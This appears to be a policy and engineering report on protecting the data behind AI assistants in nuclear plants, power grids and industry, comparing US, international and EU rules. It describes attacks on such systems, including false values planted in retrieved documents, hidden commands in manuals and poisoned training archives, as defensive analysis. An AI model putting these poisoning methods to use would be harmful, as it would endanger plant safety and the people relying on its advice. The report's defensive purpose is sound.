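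Suppose an intruder changed the switching level for the backup pumps from 15% to 5% on 1 March. The fingerprint check skipped the folder containing that setting, and an engineer notices the change on 10 April. The shift supervisor blanks the assistant's screen, and the crew returns to the panel and printed procedures. Someone should also immediately check the past day's log, in case a colleague is about to act on a false answer.

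Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may shut down more than necessary when they can't tell how far an AI incident extends. In this case a broad shutdown is justified at first, because the attacker could have used the same stolen password to change documents, procedures and sensor data. With good logs, the plant can restore unaffected functions sooner.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containing the attack. Blanking the screen first doesn't conflict with this, because it leaves the servers running and their memory intact. Staff should then copy the documents, index, logs, conversion rules and model files, and store the copies and their fingerprints offline, before they change passwords or delete the false text. They should also find out whether the plant has to report the attack.

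Next, a clean computer compares every file with a copy of the manifest kept outside the affected network. If the 40,000 documents average 5 megabytes and the computer reads 200 megabytes a second, this takes about 17 minutes. Staff also check the extracted passages and vectors, and compare the office copy of the sensor data with signed originals. A file that matches the manifest could still have contained false data when the approver signed it, so engineers should separately check any values the intruder had reason to change.

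### Why a backup may contain the tampering

Restoring last night's backup would not remove the false 5%, because that copy contains it too. If the plant keeps nightly backups for 30 days, all of them date from after 1 March. An older yearly backup might have the right switching level, but restoring it would also bring back procedures that the plant has since withdrawn.

The manifest solves much of this problem, because any file whose fingerprint matches the current manifest is the approved version, whatever the age of the backup it comes from. Staff can therefore choose a good copy of each file instead of trusting one whole backup. If no copy matches, they have to get the document from its author again. The plant should also keep a set of signed files on media that nobody can overwrite.

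Staff then build a new index on a clean machine with a freshly installed conversion program. Restoring the old index could bring back false passages, and reusing the old program could recreate them if the intruder had changed its correction rules. Staff must also delete saved notes. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of temporary data that model servers keep to avoid processing a prompt again. In 25 of 63 cases, data left over from a cancelled step changed a later decision, even though the step's text was no longer in the prompt. Clearing and rebuilding the temporary data fixed every case.

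Correcting a tampered sensor archive doesn't correct a monitoring model that has already retrained itself on the false readings. The plant has to restore a version of the model from before the tampering or train a new one on checked data.

### Past answers and the return to service

At 500 answers a day, the assistant gave about 20,000 while the false level was in place. Searching the log for the altered passage might narrow these to 60, of which perhaps 12 showed the 5% figure. Staff contact the people who received them and check how they used the information. If the false value had been a bolt torque, someone might have to go back to the pump and check the bolts.

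False answers can also remain in training handouts, work orders or draft procedures. If one of these later enters the document store, the assistant may retrieve its own earlier mistake as a new source. Staff should therefore correct these documents before importing anything again.

If the intruder hid a passage, a search for altered passages won't find the answers that should have included it. Staff can find those answers by asking the rebuilt system the important questions and comparing its answers with the logged ones. They should compare values, steps and cautions rather than wording, which will differ even if nothing was hidden.

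Before the assistant goes back into use, staff repeat the planted-error tests and try the intruder's method against the repaired system. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases with closer monitoring. The example plant could start with background questions, then allow maintenance planning, and restore emergency advice last. Someone other than the four office administrators should approve each phase. If investigators still don't know how the intruder got in, emergency advice should stay off even after a clean test, because the same route may be open.

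## How US nuclear cybersecurity rules compare with these needs

The main federal cybersecurity rule for US reactors is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the NRC issued in 2009. It requires plants to protect data as well as equipment, but only in the systems it covers, which may or may not include an advisory assistant. Whether the example plant had to protect the text in which an intruder planted the false 5%, or report the false figure, depends on how federal cybersecurity rules treat the assistant.

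### What section 73.54 protects

The current text is in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. A licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating licence, must provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat, which is the NRC's description of the attackers a plant has to withstand. The duty applies to computers, communication systems and networks associated with:

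- safety-related functions and other functions important to safety
- security functions
- emergency preparedness functions, including communication with people off the site
- support systems and equipment whose compromise would harm any of these functions

The last item covers equipment that has no safety role itself. If a digital controller runs the air conditioning in a room of safety computers, an attacker who stops the cooling could disable them, so the controller needs protection too. The clause has no exception for advisory software. Whether it covers a system depends on what would happen if somebody compromised that system.

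For all these systems, the licensee has to guard against attacks that harm the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, deny access to systems, services or data, or disrupt operation. Of the four properties that an AI system's data need, the rule names integrity and, in effect, availability, but not authenticity or freshness. A replay attack doesn't alter any readings, so to bring it under the rule, a plant would have to treat it as a disruption of operation or interpret "integrity" broadly. Either seems reasonable, and the omission probably matters little for systems that the rule covers.

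A bigger limit is that the duty to protect data applies only to systems already on the list above. Before an inspector can argue that the plant must protect the office copy of the sensor readings, they have to show that a protected function depends on that copy. Showing that someone could alter it isn't enough.

The rule can still affect an AI tool outside its scope. A licensee must evaluate any change to a protected asset before making it, so if the historian is protected, connecting a new data feed for the tool requires a review of the historian's side of the connection. The site's own analysis doesn't need NRC approval, though inspectors may examine it. Outsiders therefore usually can't find out how a plant has classified its AI tools.

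According to NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the agency's commissioners also extended section 73.54, in an October 2010 policy decision, to the "balance of plant" (the turbine, the generator and other equipment outside the reactor's own systems) wherever it has a link to radiological health and safety. A monitoring model for a large water pump is therefore not exempt merely because the pump is in the turbine hall.

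The industry has tried to narrow this scope. In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), its trade association, asked the NRC to cover only digital assets that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel, or whose failure would shut down the reactor. The NRC published its refusal seven years later in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (NRC, 2021). Whether the existing wording covers an advisory assistant is open to argument, but NEI's wording would almost certainly have excluded one.

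### From a function to a critical digital asset

Section 73.54 leaves the method to the licensee, and most of the detail is in two guidance documents. The NRC published the first, Regulatory Guide (RG) 5.71, as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), and issued Revision 1 in February 2023 as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*. The second, the industry's NEI 08-09, is a template for the cybersecurity plan that each plant must submit. An early version, NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), starts from the same duty of high assurance, and plants now use Revision 6. Neither document is compulsory, but a plant that bases its approved plan on one of them must follow that plan.

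Under RG 5.71, a team of operators, engineers and security staff starts by listing the plant's critical systems. A system is critical if it performs or affects a protected function, supports or protects another critical system, or gives an attacker a route to one. Within these systems, the team looks for critical digital assets, which are digital devices or systems that the plant must protect because their compromise could harm safety, security or emergency functions. The team works from drawings and walks through the plant, because drawings can be incomplete.

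RG 5.71 defines an "adverse impact" as a direct harmful effect on a protected function, the operation of systems and networks, or the integrity and confidentiality of data and software. Its examples include reduced reliability as well as loss of a function. It makes an exception when a compromised support system only causes a safety system to act as designed and no radiological sabotage follows. A false reading that shuts down a reactor that is operating normally would therefore usually not count as an adverse impact, even though it costs the owner money and takes a large generator off the grid.

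In the example plant, the tank's digital transmitter and its controller are critical digital assets, because the backup pumps can't work for long unless operators know when to switch the water source. The historian is probably one too if it can send data back to the controllers. The office copy and the assistant's own server are much harder to classify.

Once an asset is on the list, the plant works through a catalogue of security controls on matters such as user accounts, logs, portable media, suppliers, configuration changes and the integrity of stored and transmitted information. The plant either applies each control, substitutes a measure that protects equally well, or shows that the attack the control guards against can't reach the asset. A hypothetical plant with 500 assets and 100 controls would have 50,000 decisions to document.

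The industry wrote another guide, NEI 13-10, to reduce this burden, and the NRC credits it with streamlining the process for many assets. The guide allows lighter treatment when staff would notice a compromise and compensate for it before it caused harm. This is sensible for a device that visibly stops working, but a poor fit for a deleted digit or a level reading that drifts by 0.1 points a day, because staff may notice nothing until the pump fails.

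The catalogue still contains controls that are useful for AI data. For instance, a signed manifest could help satisfy the control on information integrity. But most of the controls date from 2010, and plant staff have to work out for themselves how they apply to extracted passages, stored vectors and prompts.

RG 5.71 also describes a network divided into five levels, with the public internet at the bottom and the most important systems at the top. Data may flow from the top level to the one below it, and from there to the site's ordinary network, but not back. Many plants enforce this with one-way gateways. The arrangement works well for sensors and controllers but badly for an AI assistant, which needs a steady supply of manuals, outside reports and updates from lower levels. If the example plant classified the assistant as a critical digital asset and moved it to a high level, staff would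 have to scan every new document and carry it across by hand. This would help protect the assistant, but the extra work would give the plant a strong reason to conclude that the assistant is not critical.

### What the rules expect of a safety channel

Safety-classified data paths must meet a second set of rules, which engineers wrote mainly to contain faults. These rules are a good standard for comparison because they set the requirements for a path that a reactor's safety depends on.

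The basic standard for safety systems is IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. NRC regulations make its 1991 edition binding for many plants. It requires the redundant parts of a safety system to be independent of each other and of equipment in lower safety classes. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers in these systems, including how they may communicate. The NRC guide RG 1.152 endorses IEEE 7-4.3.2, with some qualifications, and covers the secure development and operation of these computers. RG 1.152 mainly addresses unintended access and undesirable behaviour by connected systems, while section 73.54 covers deliberate attacks.

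Suppose four channels each measure the water level in a steam generator, and the reactor shuts down when any two show that it is too low. Each channel has its own sensor, cable, computer and power supply. A channel may send its result to the others for the vote, but it must reach that result independently. It may also send data to the historian, as long as the historian can't disturb it. To block a needed shutdown, an intruder would have to falsify three of the four channels, and breaking into the historian wouldn't help falsify any of them.

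The example assistant falls far short of these expectations:

| Expectation for a safety channel | Example assistant |
|---|---|
| It needs no data from outside the channel to reach its result | It needs the office copy, the extracted text and the search index |
| It accepts only messages of a fixed format and length | It reads free text of almost any length |
| It handles messages separately from the safety calculation, so that bad traffic can't delay or corrupt the result | It processes instructions, documents and readings in one prompt |
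| Nobody can change its software over the network while it operates | It takes in new documents and settings while running |
| It responds within a known time | Its response time varies with the question and the text it retrieves |

The assistant can still be legal and useful. These rules don't apply to it because the plant doesn't rely on it in the safety study. The separately wired alarm at 15% comes much closer to meeting them, which is a good reason to rely on the alarm in an emergency.

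The NRC is also updating this part of its rules. In December, the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, a change it expects to help applicants without affecting safety. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the agency planned to publish the final rule on 30 October 2026. An assessor should check which edition each plant must meet.

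### Three AI systems under the rules

The simplest case is a document search tool on the business network, like the first version at Diablo Canyon. Suppose an intruder changes a bolt torque in a manual from 54 to 45. An engineer copies the false value into a work order, a technician tightens the bolts to that value, and a safety-related pump leaks two months later. The pump falls under section 73.54, but the search tool affected it only through two people and a work order, which is hard to call a direct effect. Most plants would leave such a tool off their list of critical digital assets, and an inspector would have trouble objecting.

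Staff may still catch the mistake by following other rules. Appendix B's document controls apply to the approved work instruction, and staff test a pump after maintenance, though a slightly loose bolt could pass that test. The search tool comes closer to being covered by the cybersecurity rule if staff use it to decide which emergency level to declare or whom to call off site, because the rule protects emergency preparedness as a separate function.

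The second case is the example assistant, which advises operators using readings from the historian. The support-system clause arguably covers it, even if it has no official safety role. A compromised assistant may tell operators to switch at 5%, and the plant may then lose both backup pumps, which would severely impair a safety function.

A plant can counter by pointing to the word "direct" in RG 5.71's definition. The assistant has no control outputs, and the operator still has the approved procedure and the panel and is trained to use them. On this view, the assistant is a convenience for the operator, and the safety function would still work without it.

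The argument for covering the assistant under the rules seems stronger when operators consult it in emergencies. A plant that leaves the assistant off the list is assuming that they would notice bad advice and turn to the panel. If simulator tests show that crews reliably do so, the plant has a respectable case, and an assessor should ask for those results.

A learned model inside a protection system is easier to classify because it would be a critical digital asset performing a safety-related function. Its live readings would also have to meet the independence rules. The NRC recommends building security into digital safety systems from the earliest phase of development. Applicants would probably find the licensing review harder than the cybersecurity rule, because they would have to show in advance how the model behaves.

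The rules are less clear about where the model came from. Suppose all four channels run separate copies of one model, each reading only its own sensor. They satisfy the requirement for independent communication, but they share whatever the model learned. If an intruder altered the training archive so that the model learned to treat a certain kind of low level as normal, all four copies would make the same mistake and voting would not catch it. NRC policy already has designers assess software faults that could disable every channel at once. It would make sense to include altered training data in that assessment and to treat the archive as part of the safety software's development. RG 1.152's expectations for a secure development environment support treating the archive this way, but a developer might object that an old historian archive is plant data, not software.

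The table shows whether section 73.54 applies to each kind of data. "Covered" means that it clearly applies, and "arguable" means that a plant operator and an inspector could reasonably disagree.

| Data | Document search on the business network | Advisory assistant fed by the historian | Learned model in a protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and outside reports | Uncovered for planning and training, arguable for emergency duties | Arguable when operators use the answers in an emergency | Not a live input |
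| Extracted procedure text | Arguable if staff act on it, although document control covers the approved master | Arguable, with a strong case for coverage | Not a live input |
| Sensor readings as far as the controller | Not an input | Covered | Covered, and the independence rules apply too |
| Readings in the plant historian | Not an input | Covered if the historian is a critical digital asset | The channel may not depend on them |
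| Office copy of the readings | Not an input | Arguable | The channel may not depend on it |
| Data used to train the model | Uncovered | Arguable if the model retrains itself on plant data | Arguable, with a strong case for coverage |

The rules thus give the strongest protection near the sensor and the weakest in the office. The assistant's most exposed data are in the office, where four administrators can change all of them.

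A plant can act before it settles every arguable entry on the list. Even if it leaves the assistant off, it can sign the extracted text, separate the accounts and keep the logs. But these measures would then be voluntary, and a later manager could drop them to save money without breaking any commitment to the NRC.

### A second rule, for new reactors

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors of any technology. A plant licensed under Part 53 may follow either section 73.54 or a new alternative, section 73.110. RG 5.96 describes how to meet section 73.110, and the three-tier analysis applied earlier to the false digit comes from the draft revision of that guide.

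eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* shows how the approach differs. Section 73.110 starts from the two consequences used in the three-tier analysis: a release above set doses outside the plant and harm to the plant's physical security. It asks for "reasonable assurance", where section 73.54 asks for "high assurance", and the amount of protection may vary with the possible consequences. The duty to protect the integrity of data is nearly word for word the same.

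The dose limit for the public is 25 rem, or 0.25 sievert. Suppose the false 5% disabled both backup pumps at a small new reactor, but the safety study showed that nobody off-site could receive more than 2 rem even then. Under section 73.110, the plant could probably stop its analysis there and give the assistant's text no special protection, even if the accident wrecked the reactor. Section 73.54, by contrast, takes the loss of a safety-related function into account regardless of the dose.

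This approach is defensible if the rule's only purpose is to protect the public. A reactor that can't cause a large release doesn't need the same defences as one that can, and the approach rewards designers who make reactors safe without relying on software. But it also relies heavily on the safety study, which may overlook a shared weakness such as the single procedure for both backup pumps.

The wording of Section 73.110 is also less helpful for advisory systems. It has no separate clause on support systems, and it refers to functions "performed by digital assets", which does not describe an operator switching a pump by hand after reading bad advice. The rule does extend to systems "associated with" the protected functions, so there is still an argument for including the assistant, though a weaker one.

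### The proposal of June 2026

On 26 June the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules, covering everything from drug tests to guard training. It follows a presidential order of May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The cybersecurity part is short:

| Subject | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in RG 5.71 | The full catalogue | About 19% fewer, with credit for good practices that the guide doesn't list |
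| Choice between the two rules | Only for plants licensed under Part 53 | Also for new applicants under Parts 50 and 52, the older licensing rules |
| Reports of cyber events | A separate rule, section 73.77 | The general rules for reporting safety and security events |
| Review of the cybersecurity programme | Part of the physical security review | A separate review |

The NRC explains the cut in controls as a move away from "general cybersecurity hygiene" and towards safety and security. With the round numbers used above, the cut would reduce 50,000 decisions to 40,500. Its effect on AI data depends on which controls are removed, because ordinary hygiene, such as closing old accounts and limiting administrators' rights, protects the example assistant's text. But the offer of credit for unlisted practices could help, since a plant that already signs its documents and sensor readings might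 be able to count that work towards compliance.

Operating plants would remain under section 73.54, so the argument about advisory assistants would continue there. Only new plants, including those licensed under the older parts, could choose the rule that starts from the offsite radiation dose. NEI's 2014 petition sought a similar approach for the whole industry, and new applicants would now get much of it.

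The reporting change looks modest, because no licensee has ever filed a notification under section 73.77. The NRC notes that licensees have used the general reporting rules instead, so the lack of notifications doesn't show that there were no cyber events. Merging the two sets of rules would remove a duplicate and let the NRC withdraw its separate guide. The NRC also accepts an industry document, NEI 15-09, as an alternative to that guide.

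The proposal could still leave some attacks unreported. Section 73.77 allows one hour for reporting an attack that harmed a protected function and four hours for one that could have. In the example, the false 5% stood in the text for 40 days, but the main pumps never failed and nobody was hurt. If the assistant counts as a protected system, the plant would have had four hours to report the change once the engineer found it on 10 April. Under the proposal, staff would have to work out whether the event falls under rules based on the affected function. The safety rules do cover some conditions that could have prevented a safety function, but it isn't obvious that a wrong number on an advisory screen is one. Other plants with the same software would benefit from hearing about the event whether or not the rules require a report.

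The proposal is apparently not yet final. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave 23 November 2026 as the publication date. By 1 September, the expected date had moved to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. In October, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the NRC had described a different rule, on the reuse of government test data, as its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, which suggests that the security rule was not final by then. If the January date holds and the NRC keeps its proposed schedule, the security rule would take effect on 11 February 2027 and plants would have to comply by 11 July.

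The agency released a draft Revision 2 of RG 5.71 with the proposal, listed as DG-5085 in NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026). The proposal's summary of that revision mentions fewer controls and credit for existing practices. It does not mention artificial intelligence, although the draft guide for section 73.110 does. A plant that expects Revision 2 to settle how to treat its AI assistant should check the wording of DG-5085 before basing plans on it.

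### Fewer inspections

A performance-based rule states the required result and leaves the method to the plant, so its effectiveness depends on how well compliance is checked. The NRC introduced its cybersecurity inspections in phases, and the last phase, which began in 2017, verified that plants had fully implemented their programmes. According to the NRC's *Cybersecurity Enhancements*, routine inspections at operating plants now take place every three years instead of every two. Inspectors also have new guidance for choosing which critical digital assets to examine, based on risk and consequence.

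Over twelve years, a plant will therefore have four inspections instead of six. Fewer inspections may be reasonable for controllers that hardly change from one decade to the next, but AI tools change much faster. A plant that began a rollout like Diablo Canyon's just after an inspection could finish it, replace the model several times and start using the tool for new purposes before the next inspection.

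Choosing assets by consequence should lead inspectors to the right equipment, but only if the plant has classified that equipment as a critical digital asset. If the plant has decided that its AI assistant is not one, the assistant won't be among the assets inspectors choose from. They could still ask how the plant reached that decision, and for AI systems this may be the best use of their limited time.

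### Does AI need rules of its own?

The argument against new rules is that the existing ones already apply. Section 73.54 is written in terms of functions and consequences, so it doesn't become obsolete when plants buy a new kind of software. A rule written in 2026 specifically for language models that retrieve documents could look dated within two years.

The Southwest Research Institute's 2024 assessment for the NRC gives this view some support. It covered more than 500 regulatory guides and found the framework generally sufficient. It sorted the potential gaps into eight categories, including guides that assume a person will perform an action, software for critical applications, and training. None of the categories is specifically about cybersecurity, so the finding is only weak evidence that the framework addresses deliberate tampering. A guide can be adequate for judging whether a model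 works on data that haven't been tampered with, yet not help decide who may change those data.

The NRC evidently considers that question open. In May 2026 it commissioned work to map the risks of AI against RG 5.71. The results are unlikely to have shaped the draft Revision 2, dated 23 June. The NRC's cybersecurity branch also reports research on how AI could help analyse cyber events, and on the benefits and risks of using it in a plant's cybersecurity infrastructure. That work is useful, but using AI to look for intruders is a different problem from protecting the documents that a plant's AI reads.

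Industry's argument for flexibility rests largely on cost. The NRC estimates that the June proposal, which covers far more than cybersecurity, would save industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal in an NRC press release as "focusing on credible risks" without compromising security. There is also a real safety argument for flexibility, because staff who spend their days documenting why a control doesn't apply to a harmless device have less time for the four administrators' passwords.

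Critics worry about whether the NRC still has the judgement that flexible rules require. FedScoop reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Senators at the hearing raised the possibility of skipped steps. These remarks were about the NRC's workload and licensing in general, not the cybersecurity proposal, but the concern applies there too. A new inspector can follow a checklist, but deciding whether an advisory assistant could indirectly disable two pumps takes someone who understands the plant, the procedures and the software.

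So the disagreement is more about who should draw the boundary of the protected systems than about AI. Each plant now draws it in an analysis the public can't see, and inspectors sample the result every three years. To fix this, the NRC could add a few pages to RG 5.71 rather than write a separate AI regulation, which seems unnecessary. The new pages would cover when advice to operators counts as support for a safety function, whether extracted procedure text needs the same protection as the approved master copy, and what evidence a plant must have before it relies on operators to catch false data.

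## How rules for other critical facilities compare

The NRC's main rule protects systems according to the plant functions they support. Other regimes base protection on the information itself, how quickly an error does harm, the company that runs the facility, or the purpose a supplier declares for its product. Some of these regimes cover the example assistant and others do not, although its data and weaknesses are the same in every case.

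### International nuclear guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes security guidance that countries can write into their own rules. Under its main technical guide, *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), a plant assigns each function a security level. The system that performs the function gets the same level, and the plant groups systems into zones and controls the connections between them.

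The IAEA also protects "sensitive information", which it defines as information in any form whose unauthorised disclosure, alteration, destruction or loss could compromise nuclear security. This could settle a case that the US rule leaves open, in which someone deletes a digit from a procedure to disable the backup pumps. That is sabotage, so a regulator could treat the extracted procedure text as sensitive information without first proving that the server belongs to a safety system. In practice this may not happen often, because staff tend to think of sensitive information as secrets, and hundreds of workers can read a pump procedure.

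IEC 62645 is the international standard for the cybersecurity of a nuclear plant's instrumentation, control and electrical systems. It sorts these systems into three security degrees by the worst result an attack could have. Those results include damaged equipment and lost output as well as danger, so the standard takes into account a false reading that shuts down a healthy reactor, while the NRC's guide would usually disregard it. The standard also covers attacks that corrupt operators' displays. But it doesn't apply to an assistant on the office network, which isn't one of the plant's control systems. It therefore covers the sensor readings well up to the gateway, but not the documents and extracted procedures.

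The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. According to Hansen, the principles recommend continuous monitoring, a modular design, data integrity and clear documentation, and the regulators don't expect every country to adopt them. The principles apply to any AI system in a nuclear plant, so they cover all three data paths. Plants don't have to follow them, so an assessor can use them to ask how a plant protects its data but can't cite the plant for violating them.

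### Fifteen minutes on the power grid

In the United States and much of Canada, owners of large power plants, transmission lines and control centres must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The standards cover a programmable device, including the data in it, if its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes start when the device should have worked or when it worked wrongly. When assessing the harm, owners can't assume that a spare line or generator would make up for the loss.

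The test divides advisory tools by how fast people act on them. Suppose a grid control centre uses three:

- One reads live power flows and recommends how to relieve an overloaded line. Operators act within five minutes, so bad advice could trip the line within 15.
- Another helps plan tomorrow's maintenance outages. Its errors take hours to matter, so it is outside the test.
- A third predicts wear in large transformers. Its errors take weeks, so it is outside too, although a destroyed transformer can take more than a year to replace.

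Even the first tool may not be covered, because the definition doesn't mention people who act on advice. The supporting guidance favours including the tool, since it lists operators' awareness of the grid's condition among the services that matter. An owner could still argue, as under the NRC's rule, that operators would check other screens first.

The limit makes sense for a grid, where supply and demand have to match from second to second. It would work badly for altered documents. In the nuclear example, the first pump fails 42 minutes after the missed switch, so a 15-minute test would leave the assistant out. (The CIP standards exempt systems under an NRC cybersecurity plan in any case.)

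Sharing an AI system across generating units can also subject a site to stricter CIP requirements, which apply to shared systems that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more at one site within 15 minutes. In a gas plant with four separately controlled 500-megawatt units, no unit's own controls reach that threshold. An AI system that advises the operators of all four might reach it, because a single false value could lead them to shut down three units.

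Owners must restrict network access to covered devices, manage accounts and security updates, and record each device's approved software and open network ports. For the most important systems, they must compare each device with this record at least every 35 days. The record doesn't include the text of operating instructions, so the comparison wouldn't detect a changed limit in them. Another standard protects information about these systems, but mainly against disclosure.

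The CIP standards do protect some live data directly, requiring owners to guard real-time monitoring data against unauthorised change while it travels between control centres. The requirement doesn't cover readings sent from a substation to a control centre. On that route, someone could alter the few meter readings needed for the hidden attack that Liu and colleagues described.

### General industry

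Factories, refineries and water plants often use IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. Companies have to follow it only where a contract or regulator requires it. The owner decides which equipment the analysis covers, divides it into zones and gives each zone a target security level. Level 1 is meant to stop careless or accidental violations, and level 2 is meant to stop simple deliberate attacks. Level 3 is meant to stop attackers with specialist skills and moderate resources, and level 4 is meant to stop those with extensive resources, such as the attackers behind Stuxnet.

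The standards' system-integrity requirements fit AI data fairly well:

| Requirement | Use for the example assistant | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protect messages in transit, with cryptography at levels 3 and 4 | Signed sensor readings | A level 2 zone may send readings without cryptographic protection |
| Detect, record and report unauthorised changes to stored software and information | Fingerprint checks on documents and passages | A document that was false on arrival passes |
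| Check the form and content of inputs that affect control | Range checks on sensor values | Software can't check free text in this way |
| Put outputs in a predetermined state when normal operation fails | A blank screen and a return to the panel | The system may appear to work normally while its data are false |

The biggest gap arises because the owner chooses the boundary. An owner who draws it at the one-way gateway leaves out the office copy, the document store and the extracted procedures, but can still meet every requirement that applies inside the boundary. An assessor should therefore check the boundary before the security levels.

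### The European Union's two approaches

The NIS2 directive of 2022 defines its scope by organisation, and mainly covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including electricity, gas, water, transport and health. Once a company is covered, so is every network and information system that it uses for its operations or services. The text server, the search index and the office copy are therefore in scope, and nobody has to prove that the assistant supports a safety function.

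NIS2 defines security as protecting the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data. Unlike the US nuclear rule, this definition includes authenticity, but neither includes freshness. Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures in areas such as access control, backups, suppliers and cryptography. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, usually, a final report within a month after that. An incident can be significant if it was capable of causing severe disruption, so the false 5% would probably qualify if a European company found it, even though it harmed nobody in 40 days.

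The directive covers all three data paths but gives little detail on any of them. A company with good passwords and firewalls could argue that it has done enough without signing any documents. National laws also differ, and member states may apply their own rules to nuclear activities linked to national security.

The AI Act, by contrast, starts from what an AI system is for. Its strict requirements apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, counts six high-risk uses in critical infrastructure: safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Nuclear safety isn't listed separately, so a nuclear plant is covered as a supplier of electricity.

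It is unclear whether the example assistant is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, are not binding. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft counts infrastructure AI as a safety component only if it directly protects physical integrity, and excludes tools that only inform people, improve efficiency or serve cybersecurity. That seems to exclude the assistant. But Cuatrecasas also reports that a system that makes specific recommendations can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks, and the assistant recommends when to switch the pumps' water source.

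In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the test for a safety component by excluding AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience. A second clause overrides this exclusion if the system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Because of this override, a supplier would have a weak case for calling the assistant a convenience if operators rely on it in emergencies, even though the supplier determines its intended purpose. The supplier might still argue that an assistant that accurately repeated a false document didn't malfunction. A court would have to decide, but the override would mean little if a supplier could avoid it by blaming the input.

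The same law postponed the requirements for the six infrastructure uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. Industrial machinery moves to its own regulation, for which the Commission must write matching AI requirements that apply by that same day.

A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A plant could therefore introduce the assistant in November 2027 and keep adding documents for years, since new documents probably don't change the design, though replacing the language model might. If the system is intended for public authorities, its supplier and user must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a state-owned operator should find out whether it counts as a public authority.

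### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 contains the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The European Commission's *Article 15* says high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, suppliers must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the article defines as manipulation of the training data. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

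Data poisoning in this sense covers an intruder who falsifies the archive from which a monitoring model learns. It doesn't cover corpus poisoning, because the assistant reads the document store while running and never trains on it. A hidden command in a manual fits better under the clause on inputs that make the model err. A false torque value is harder to classify, because the model correctly reports the 45 it read. The general duty to resist altered outputs probably covers it if the intruder exploited a weakness in the system. An engineer who misuses a legitimate right to edit documents may be neither unauthorised nor a third party.

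The article also mainly binds suppliers. The plant, as the user, must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but false data can appear to meet that standard. The plant must also arrange human oversight and keep logs.

The EU's AI Act now also lets a supplier satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements for a high-risk system by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. That law requires products to protect stored and processed data against changes the user hasn't authorised. This requirement applies more directly to a document store than Article 15's mention of "data poisoning" does, but neither law prevents a plant from giving 80 engineers write access to the store.

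### Government advice on data, oversight and fallback

Three recent guides give more practical detail. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), written with US and foreign partner agencies, covers the data that AI systems learn from and use. CISA and its partners published the guide on AI in operational technology in December 2025. CISA and other US departments published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* in April 2026. "Zero trust" means a system checks each request for access instead of trusting everything inside the network. None of the guides creates legal duties.

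The NSA recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from, which users can add to but not delete from. The original author signs the first version of the data, and whoever changes it signs the revision. The advice on signatures is aimed at datasets for training and fine-tuning models, so a plant has to work on its own to extend it to retrieved documents. The NSA also recommends checksums alongside cryptographic hashes, although checksums alone don't protect against tampering.

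It also calls for signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge. This is sensible for a plant, whose documents may stay in use for 40 years. The signatures add little data to a manifest but more to sensor records. One common type of quantum-resistant signature takes about 3,300 bytes, so signing a batch every second would add roughly 286 megabytes a day instead of 5.5.

CISA puts signing ahead of encryption for plant networks. Most of these networks have neither, and owners often switch off the security options in newer equipment to make it work with older devices. If a device can't sign its messages, CISA suggests sending them through a tunnel between gateways, which protects them only on that part of the route.

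CISA favors signatures partly because an expired certificate need not stop operations, as it can with encryption. This suits a controller, which has to keep running. An advisory assistant can be stricter and reject expired data, provided the crew can work without it.

CISA also recommends separate read and write permissions for each sensor tag, and no direct link between the system that manages office accounts and the one that manages plant accounts. In the example, the four office administrators' passwords would then not give access to the plant historian. The December guide adds that plants should push data out to the AI system through one-way transfers and a staging area that staff audit, so the AI does not need a persistent connection into the plant.

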